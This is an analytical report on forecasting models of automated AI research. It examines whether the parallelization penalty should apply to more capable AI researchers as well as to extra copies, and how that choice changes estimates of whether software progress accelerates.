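AI systems do all the thinking, so A replaces L inside the brackets and grows in proportion to software. A already includes capability and speed, converted into copies, so a gain in either has the same effect as extra copies. The combined exponent on thinking is αλ, or 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at the median values of α and λ.

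The penalty therefore also applies to capability, because Davidson and Houlden count a better model's extra output as extra copies, and the equation then discounts those copies for getting in each other's way. A model that counts as four copies speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.3, or 1.52.

Suppose instead that one copy working alone achieves the fourfold gain, and that a team of such copies keeps all of it. Then only the shortage of experiments limits the gain, and progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.5, or 2. Achieving that by adding copies alone would take about ten times as many, so by Davidson and Houlden's definition the better model should count as ten copies instead of four. For a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the speed-up would be 10 instead of 4.

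The treatment of thinking speed raises a similar problem. When Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial effect of 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast as people, they exempted speed from the penalty, λ. In the simulation that starts from this estimate, they converted later gains in speed into copies. Unless the conversion gives speed extra weight, the penalty applies to those gains as well.

The size of the discount also depends on λ. At 0.4, the value Davidson preferred in the earlier comments, the combined exponent is 0.2, so the same fourfold gain multiplies the speed of progress by 1.32 if the penalty applies and still by 2 if it doesn't. Davidson and Houlden call their conversion speculative, and in an appendix they check their results with a version that counts only gains in running efficiency.

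### Small steps instead of one large comparison

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the model might understate the value of smarter researchers. The reader argued that an AI system more intelligent than anyone before it will find many ideas that are easy for it and nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson agreed that a large part of the progress, probably most of it, would come from greater intelligence rather than more copies or faster thinking. He defended the conversion by saying that it never directly compares a genius with a crowd of ordinary researchers.

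Instead, he compares researchers who differ only slightly in ability. Several average researchers can plausibly match one who is a little better than average, even if no number of them could match a genius. In his illustration, raising every researcher's ability by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely abilities spread around the average) has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by the same factor.

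Six steps of this kind speed up progress by a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11. They also count as 3^6, or 729, copy-equivalents. Davidson uses this number only to record the six improvements, and doesn't believe that 729 average researchers could make progress that fast. The forecast is sound if each improvement multiplies the pace by 1.5.

He acknowledges that the model also assumes unlimited returns to extra copies, which he calls "unrealistic in the extreme" for literal copies. But if most of the supposed copies are really gains in capability, and those gains keep helping, a formula with no upper limit on returns may be appropriate. He hopes the two unrealistic assumptions, treating capability as copies and giving copies unlimited returns, roughly cancel out.

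This defence works best if the first step measures the pace of progress directly. If a survey or experiment shows that better researchers speed up a laboratory by a factor of 1.5, a modeller can convert that speedup into copies and back without changing it, whatever the penalty exponent, as long as both conversions use the same one. But the paper's main evidence measures individual output. If researchers one standard deviation better each do three times as much alone, the modeller still has to find out how much faster a team of them would make progress. Counting each of them as three copies assumes that the full penalty applies, even when the difference in ability is small.

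The assumption of equal steps has some support within the human range. The developers of the AI Futures Model, another forecasting model, surveyed 12 people about differences in research taste. They compared the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the researchers came from a population of 1,000 and 0.95 if they came from a population of 100, so the steps looked almost equal. The survey is weak evidence even about people because it had so few respondents.

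Above the human range, the steps could grow or shrink. Davidson found the reader's argument for larger steps interesting and suggested testing it on the very best human researchers, who should benefit increasingly from ideas that nobody else can reach. He guessed that this would tend to raise his estimate. But gains in judgement might shrink if an experiment's outcome depends on things no researcher could predict. Small errors in the size of each step compound, so ten steps of 1.5 multiply the pace by 58, while ten of 1.4 multiply it by only 29.

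Whether the two errors cancel depends on how much of the growth in software consists of literal copies. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. At two doublings of copies per doubling of efficiency, a millionfold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to a trillionfold increase in copies. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 million for capability. Capability therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth when measured in doublings, as Davidson's defence requires.

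The thousandfold increase in literal copies still matters, because if the extra copies were all above Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers, the formula would overstate the pace by a factor of 1,000^0.3, or about eight. The errors would cancel only if capability were worth correspondingly more than Davidson and Houlden assume, which nothing in the model ensures.

### A check against researchers' guesses

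In the discussion, Davidson compared his assumptions with a separate estimate. His median values imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute speeds up progress by a factor of 4, which matches the combined exponent of 0.3, since 100^0.3 is about 4.

For the comparison, he used a survey of AI researchers from the work on *AI 2027*. It gives two relevant figures:

- If top researchers replaced everyone at an actual laboratory, progress would be 2.5 times as fast.
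- If top researchers replaced everyone at a laboratory staffed entirely by median researchers, it would be 6.25 times as fast.

The first figure is lower because a real laboratory already employs some top researchers. Davidson initially used the first figure and found that a tenfold increase in effective compute would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.5. Another commenter pointed out that an AI developer replaces every copy at once, so the second figure was correct. Davidson agreed, and the estimate rose to 2.2.

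Converting these figures to effective compute requires an estimate of how much effective compute separates a median researcher from a top one. Davidson and Houlden treat the median technical expert at a leading AI company as the thousandth best in the world. They cite Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute improves a system's rank within a profession by a factor of 100 million. At that rate, moving from thousandth to first takes 2.25 tenfold increases in effective compute. If a 6.25-fold speed-up is spread evenly over them, each tenfold increase multiplies speed by about 2.26, close to Davidson's 2.2.

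The table compares these estimates with the evidence in the paper. The conversions, calculated for this report, use a combined exponent of 0.3.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up from a tenfold gain in efficiency | Copies with the same effect | Doublings of copies per doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, before the correction | 1.5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Survey, after the correction | 2.2 | 14 | 1.1 |
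| Small machine-learning experiments | 3.2 | 50 | 1.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden's median | 4.0 | 100 | 2 |
| Studies of human productivity | 5.6 | 316 | 2.5 |

The gap between 2.2 and 4 is the difference between 14 copies and 100. Davidson considered the original gap fairly large, and said he might have given capability too much weight. He was also suspicious of the survey estimate, because it seemed to imply that training a model with twice the effective compute would help less than running twice as many copies. That was true before the correction, when the better model sped up progress by 13 percent and the extra copies by 23 percent. After the correction, the better model speeds up progress by 27 percent, slightly more than the extra copies.

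Part of the remaining gap arises because the survey covers only better researchers, while Greenblatt's estimate assumes that the developer also uses some of the extra compute to run more copies and make them think faster. If those gains count as ordinary copies, they multiply the speed-up from each tenfold increase by about 1.5, raising it from 2.26 to 3.4. A speed-up of 3.4 is equivalent to about 60 copies and is fairly close to Davidson's 4. As Davidson noted, the survey estimate would also be higher if the developer devoted everything to capability.

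The number of copies in the table is very sensitive to the exponent. Davidson and Houlden consider combined exponents from 0.15 to 0.6. The same 2.2-fold speed-up corresponds to about 190 copies at 0.15 but only 4 at 0.6. A forecaster who trusts the survey would do better to put the speed-up directly into the model than to quote a number of copies, because the respondents guessed how fast a whole laboratory would go.

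However, their answers can't show whether the penalty applies to capability. With α = 0.5, a 2.2-fold speed-up could come from researchers who each do 4.8 times as much alone and face no penalty, or from researchers who each do 14 times as much alone and face the full penalty at λ = 0.6. To distinguish these, the survey would also have needed a question about how much more a top researcher achieves alone.

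### One extra researcher for each unit of efficiency

Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Davidson, use a simpler exchange rate. If every software improvement makes AI systems cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, almost by definition. Chan and colleagues apply the same proportional rule when developers use gains in training efficiency to build more capable systems, which is the assumption they call potentially questionable. With E for effective researchers and k for a constant, both cases give

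E = kA

This rule makes a tenfold gain in training efficiency worth ten researchers, compared with 100 for Davidson and Houlden. With the combined exponent of 0.3, ten researchers speed up progress by a factor of 2, slightly less than the corrected survey estimate. (Chan and colleagues leave limits on experimental compute out of their own calculation and use a λ of 1.40, so they get a much larger effect.)

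Both exchange rates set the number of copies equal to training efficiency raised to a power, which is 1 for Chan and colleagues and 2 for Davidson and Houlden. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. If that is true, neither power is right for a large jump in ability, though one of them might describe a small improvement well.

The available estimates of how quickly research effort improves AI software are based on training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on running efficiency. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns are on the two measures, and they call for a weighted combination of both. Choosing the weights would still require evidence about the same exchange rate between better researchers and more researchers.

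### Keeping research taste out of the penalty

In the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better research taste makes each experiment worth more and is not converted into extra copies. Better coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster. The developers expect taste to drive most of any software intelligence explosion, because faster coding helps less and less once a laboratory runs short of compute for experiments.

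With T for research taste and X for the rate at which a laboratory gets through experiments, the model's idea equation is

dA/dt = T X A^(1−β)

Taste has an exponent of 1, so doubling it doubles the pace of discovery. The parallelization penalty applies only inside X, which combines coding labour, L, with experimental compute, C:

X = [w C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

The 0.5 is the model's λ, so doubling coding labour, whether from people or AI systems, raises its effective amount by only about 41 percent. The 0.65 is a similar discount on compute, and w is the weight on compute. The median ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, so there is a ceiling on what extra coding labour can achieve.

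Under these equations, taste is far more valuable than extra coders. The table shows how much more coding labour a laboratory would need to match a given improvement in taste, assuming that compute is fixed and, for illustration, starts with the same weight as coding. The last column shows how many copies would produce the same speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model.

| Improvement in taste | Increase in coding labour with the same effect | Increase in copies in Davidson and Houlden's model |
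|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 times | 10 times |
| 3.7 times | 370 times | 78 times |
| 10 times | 140,000 times | 2,200 times |
| 100 times | Impossible | 4.6 million times |

Coding labour cannot produce the last row because, with these weights, an unlimited supply of it would speed up experiments at most 87-fold. The real ceiling is very uncertain, and the developers' 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2-fold to 201-fold. If the true figure is 2, no number of extra coders could match even a threefold improvement in taste.

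The comparison also depends on what the extra copies do. In Davidson and Houlden's model, copies do every kind of research thinking, while here they only write code. Running more copies of a system with excellent taste would not raise T, because T measures average quality.

The developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. This is lower than the 6.25 in Davidson's survey check, although both figures compare roughly the best of a thousand researchers with the median. The two figures needn't agree, because the survey was about generally better researchers and the 3.7 covers only taste. If taste rises by the same factor with each of the 3.1 standard deviations between the two researchers, that factor is about 1.5, which is also the number in Davidson's illustration.

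The two approaches are therefore closer on extrapolation than they look. In the AI Futures Model, an AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor. Nine standard deviations above the median would mean taste of around 50. One commenter had no idea whether someone that far above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied that they also cap taste, which makes growth slower than exponential, but that an exponential is a good approximation near the human range.

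Each time effective compute doubles, taste doubles m times. If training compute, coding and experiments are fixed, only better software raises effective compute, so taste, T, grows in proportion to A^m. Progress then accelerates through better taste alone if m is greater than β. With the parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the chance of this is 38 percent. If the penalty applied to taste as it does to coding labour, m would have to be more than twice β.

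Keeping taste separate has its own problems. Coding and taste may be two ends of one range of tasks, from small decisions to large ones. A programmer who chooses which part of an experiment to build first is already using some research judgement. If there is no clear boundary, the modellers' choice of where to draw it determines how much of an improvement faces the penalty. The model also uses the same λ for people and AI systems, though the developers agree that it should ideally differ.

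An exponent of 1 also doesn't account for copies with the same taste choosing the same experiments. The model averages taste across the staff. AI systems replace the people they surpass, so the average rises slowly at first and then faster. But a few people with exceptional taste may set the direction for everyone else, which would give them far more influence than the average gives them. The developers considered replacing the average with something more realistic, but ran out of time.

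Another commenter argued that taste depends on experience. Researchers learn which experiments are promising by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and that knowledge becomes less reliable as the field moves on to new problems. If so, T depends on X. A laboratory that can't run many experiments would struggle to improve its taste, and a system that has read every textbook would start with a large advantage that gradually wears off.

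METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids these choices by not separating taste from coding. In most of its simulations, AI systems automate 99 percent of AI research by the early to mid 2030s. This simpler approach may be enough to forecast when automation arrives, but METR notes that the AI Futures Model can forecast what happens afterwards because it has a separate phase for research taste.

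Evaluators can at least begin to measure taste directly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work in some situations. Evaluators could use a similar test to measure how much better one model's choices are than another's. To turn the result into a value for T, they would also have to give both models the same experimental budget and measure how much progress each model's choices produced.

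## How much the answer changes the forecast

Whether the parallelization penalty applies to better researchers matters most to a forecast when r is close to 1. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so the answer could determine whether automated research speeds up or slows down in their forecast. The answer also strongly affects how quickly progress accelerates.

### A condition that separates copies from capability

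The condition below, derived for this report, extends Davidson and Houlden's equations to treat copies and capability separately.

Suppose AI systems do all the thinking in software research and the developer's computing power stays the same. Each improvement in software then gives the developer some mixture of more copies and better ones. Let A be the level of the software, and let s be the share of its improvement, measured in doublings, that goes into more copies. The number of copies, N, is proportional to A^s. The capability of each copy, q, is what it produces working alone, and is proportional to A^(1−s). If s is 0.25, a sixteenfold improvement in software (four doublings) doubles the number of copies and makes each one eight times as capable.

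With fixed computing power for experiments, and leaving out constants, the idea equation becomes

dA/dt = N^(αλ) q^(αθ) A^(1−β)

Substituting for N and q shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to A raised to the power α(λs + θ(1 − s)) − β. Progress accelerates when this power is positive, so the condition is

α(λs + θ(1 − s)) > β

The left side measures how much research speeds up when software improves, and the right side measures how much harder the next improvement is to find. Dividing the left side by the right gives r.

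Davidson and Houlden's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. With these, the extra thinking from a sixteenfold improvement speeds up research by a factor of 2.3 if the full penalty applies to quality, and by 3.5 if none does. Fishing-out halves both factors, so software grows 15 percent faster than before in the first case and 74 percent faster in the second.

The table gives the results of this report's calculation for three cases.

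| Treatment of quality | r | Length of each doubling of software, compared with the last | Doublings of software before its growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | 1.2 | 97 percent | 20 |
| No penalty, a quarter of gains in copies (s = 0.25) | 1.8 | 87 percent | 5 |
| No penalty, all gains in quality (s = 0) | 2.0 | 84 percent | 4 |

The middle row follows Davidson and Houlden's own accounting, in which a quarter of the benefit of more efficient training comes from models that are cheaper to run. The small differences between the percentages compound with each doubling. With the full penalty, the twentieth doubling takes about half as long as the first. With no penalty on quality, it takes about a fourteenth as long in the middle row.

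The exemption also raises the chance that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts that chance at 58 percent. Raising every value in the range by half, as in the middle row, increases it to 77 percent. If all the gains go into quality, it is 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that progress slows down from the start.

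### Why a harsher penalty on numbers makes the exemption worth more

We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady historical growth. Tadepalli finds the same in a model with many research tasks. Davidson and Houlden allow for this in their simulations by drawing r and the product αλ separately. When they draw a high value of αλ, β automatically rises, which keeps the simulation consistent with the evidence on r.

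If the penalty applies to everything, λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but r alone determines which of the two happens. If quality is exempt, the measured r has to be multiplied by

s + (1 − s)/λ

This factor grows as λ falls. Suppose two forecasters accept a measured r of 1.2, but one believes λ is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.8. With α = 0.5, the first must also believe that β, the strength of fishing-out, is only 0.17, because progress under such a heavy penalty would otherwise have been slower. The second must believe it is 0.33. If better researchers face no penalty, they have only fishing-out to overcome, and the first forecaster thinks fishing-out is weak.

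The table applies the formula to a measured r of 1.2, with a quarter of the gains in copies.

| λ | r if quality is exempt | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Measured r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 80 percent | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 84 percent | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 87 percent | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 91 percent | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 94 percent | 1.00 |
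| 1.4 | 0.9 | 102 percent | 1.27 |

A forecaster who uses the lowest value of λ and exempts researcher quality from the penalty should therefore expect acceleration even if the measured r is as low as 0.3. In the last row, the exemption changes the forecast from acceleration to a slowdown.

The calculation assumes that λ is the same for AI copies as for the people in the historical data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it should be closer to 1 for AI, on the grounds that around half of the apparent penalty in human research comes from falling average ability. Removing that half would raise λ for copies from 0.6 to 0.8 and leave β at 0.25, since β was fitted to the human data. With the full penalty on quality, r would rise from 1.2 to 1.6, and with no penalty on quality it would rise from 1.8 to 1.9. Most of the total increase from 1.2 to 1.9 would come from the smaller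 penalty on copies, and exempting quality would add 0.3 instead of 0.6.

### The steps behind an r of 1.2

Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 by making five adjustments to an estimate from computer vision. Epoch AI found that each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. The first adjustment converts training efficiency into copies, counting each doubling of efficiency as two doublings of copies. The last column, calculated for this report, omits that adjustment and keeps the other four.

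| Adjustment | r after the adjustment | r without the capability step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More capable models | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | 2.0 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Returns that worsen as software improves | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The second upward adjustment covers techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting, which the computer-vision estimate leaves out. The first downward adjustment accounts for past researchers being able to run more experiments each year. Davidson and Houlden keep it fairly small because the number of near-frontier experiments did not rise.

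The next adjustment is for improvements that work only on larger computers. Each increase in scale may have given researchers a new supply of easy discoveries, which would run out if the scale stopped growing. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which partly removes this effect, and found that it doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's figure was 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. For the last adjustment, they assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which they place about ten factors of ten away. They estimate that software will have covered three of those ten by 2030, so they reduce r by about 30 percent.

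Without the capability step, the chain ends at 0.6 and progress slows down. Since every adjustment is proportional, the final r is 0.6 times the number of doublings of copies that a forecaster assigns to each doubling of training efficiency. It passes 1 when that number passes about 1.7, which is almost exactly what the small machine-learning experiments suggest. The studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, which gives an r of 1.5. The survey of AI researchers suggests 1.1, and r is then 0.7. (The survey answers describe the pace of a whole laboratory, so exempting quality from the penalty would not raise this last figure.)

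So the forecast of acceleration depends on the least certain of these adjustments. In their appendix on running efficiency alone, Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and reduce it to about 1, because running efficiency tends to improve more slowly than training efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to include other ways of making models more efficient, such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and storing a model's numbers less precisely. They consider this range broadly consistent with their median of 1.2.

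But the appendix omits the three downward adjustments. Applying them would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, entirely below the threshold. The adjustments may be too severe for some of these techniques. For example, checking whether a compressed model still works takes far less computing power than training a new one, so a fixed supply of computers might be less of an obstacle. Still, on a like-for-like comparison, extra copies alone don't sustain acceleration at the median, so sustaining it also requires gains in capability.

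Exempting quality from the penalty raises r from 1.0 to 1.5 at 1.7 doublings of copies for each doubling of training efficiency, and from 1.2 to 1.8 at 2 doublings. That conversion rate could then be considerably too high without changing the direction of the forecast.

### The same test with a λ above one

Chan and colleagues combine their λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01. This gives an r of 1.39, so each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

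This result depends on their rule for converting better software into effective researchers, E = kA. A more general version is

E = kA^η

where η is the number of times E doubles when software doubles, so their rule sets η to 1. In general, progress accelerates when λη exceeds β, which with their figures means that η must be above about 0.72. The table, calculated for this report, keeps everything else in their forecast the same.

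| η | Length of each doubling of software, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 124 percent | Never |
| 0.72 | 100 percent | Never |
| 0.8 | 93 percent | 55 months |
| 1 | 76 percent | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 47 percent | 8 months |
| 2 | 29 percent | 6 months |

The lowest value in the table is realistic if developers use better training only to get the same performance from a smaller model. By the reasoning in Davidson and Houlden's appendix, running efficiency then rises with the square root of training efficiency, so η is 0.5 and progress slows down. Their main conversion is at the other end of the table, with an η of 2.

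Cunningham and colleagues provide figures for a separate estimate. They write effective AI labour as K·C^γ, where K is the computing power for running AI researchers and C is a measure of capability based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier work on trading off computing power between training and running models implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises C by about 6.5 percent. Multiplying this by γ gives an η of roughly 1 to 2, all of which is above the threshold. However, they warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

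Their own condition is stricter because they also multiply by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. If that share were one half, and their rough estimate of 1 for the return to research still held, the loop would have a strength of 0.5 to 1.0, where anything above 1 sustains acceleration. Exempting quality at λ = 0.6 would raise this to between 0.8 and 1.6, so the treatment of quality could again decide whether acceleration is sustained. Both ranges were calculated for this report.

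With Chan and colleagues' own λ, however, exempting quality has the opposite effect. Their λ is above 1, so adding researchers speeds up discovery more than proportionally, and the exemption removes this bonus from improvements in quality. If every copy does twice as much alone, discovery becomes 2.6 times as fast with quality inside the exponent but only twice as fast with quality outside it.

| Treatment of quality in Chan and colleagues' forecast | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
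|---|---|---|
| Inside the exponent | 1.39 | 17 months |
| Outside, a quarter of gains in copies | 1.09 | 67 months |
| Outside, all gains in quality | 0.99 | Never |

Whether the bonus should also apply to better researchers depends on its cause. If a larger field progresses faster because its members share more datasets and tools, doubling the number each researcher produces could have the same effect as doubling the size of the field. But if the bonus comes from specialisation, making every researcher better would not add specialists.

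The bonus may also come from counting papers instead of people. If λ were 0.6 and the estimate of r were still 1.39, exempting quality from the penalty would raise r to 2.1 instead of lowering it to 1.09. A forecaster who takes r from one source and λ from another therefore needs to check that both count researchers the same way.

### What these calculations leave out

**Ceilings on software.** With constant exponents, progress that starts to accelerate never stops accelerating. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, which in the median case is 44 doublings away. With the full penalty, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about seven doublings, when progress is about 15 percent faster than at the start. Applying the same rule to a starting r of 1.8 gives about 20 doublings of acceleration and a peak about five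 times the starting pace. If all the gains go into exempt quality, the peak is about ten times that pace. A ceiling therefore makes the treatment of quality more important to the peak speed, because an r that starts at 1.2 soon falls below 1.

**Training time.** A developer can often run its existing model more efficiently without retraining it, but greater capability may require a new training run. Chan and colleagues note that these runs can take three months or more. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first doubling of software after full automation takes about 11 days. At that pace, software could double eight times before a three-month run finished.

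Forethought expects better algorithms to make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. Davidson and Houlden model retraining by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software. With the full penalty, the pace then doubles after 21 doublings of software instead of 20. With quality exempt and a quarter of the gains in copies, it doubles after six instead of five, so each doubling of software takes 89 percent as long as the last instead of 87 percent. Retraining slows progress more in a faster explosion, but at these values it removes only a small part of the exemption's benefit. Developers could also avoid some of the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run.

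Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter because computing power for experiments stops growing, but their own formula would justify a larger cut. If experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed with α = 0.5 would halve r. The chain would then end at 0.8 with the full penalty and 1.2 with quality exempt. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds, the results are 0.5 and 0.8, so progress slows down with or without the exemption.

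These figures still assume that experiments set no ceiling. One of Forethought's cases has a ceiling of about 30 times, which makes α fall as thinking becomes more abundant. A calculation for this report uses that ceiling, starts from α = 0.5, and applies the penalty only to thinking. With the full penalty, progress accelerates for about four doublings of software. If quality is exempt and a quarter of the gains go into copies, the acceleration lasts for nearly eight doublings but still ends.

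The condition also assumes that AI has automated all research. Tadepalli's model instead allows for tasks that AI cannot do. In this model, acceleration requires both the return to taking over new tasks and the return to higher productivity on automated tasks to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07 respectively, and both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the simulations.

The second return includes gains from doing automated tasks better. If a quarter of the productivity gains came from quality that faced no penalty, this return would rise from 1.07 to about 1.25 at λ = 0.6. By this report's approximation, the chance that it exceeds 1 would rise from 56 to roughly 70 percent. This modest change matters because the central estimate is close to the threshold of 1.

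**Trading copies for capability.** The calculations treat s as given, but developers can choose how to divide computing power between training better models and running copies. Suppose a developer can train a better model by giving up half of its copies. With the full penalty, this speeds up research only if each new copy does more than twice as much as an old one. With no penalty on quality and λ = 0.6, an improvement of more than 52 percent is enough, because losing half the copies slows research by less than half. If developers found that the penalty did not apply to quality, they would therefore put more of their computing power into training better models, and s would fall.

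Doubling capability could also mean giving up a larger share of copies as models improve. If it left the developer running only a quarter as many, keeping the copies would be better even with no penalty on quality, because quadrupling the number of copies gives a factor of 2.3 at λ = 0.6 and the upgrade gives only 2. Forecasters would need to know how much a doubling reduces the number of copies, as well as θ, to predict how much of each software improvement goes into better researchers.
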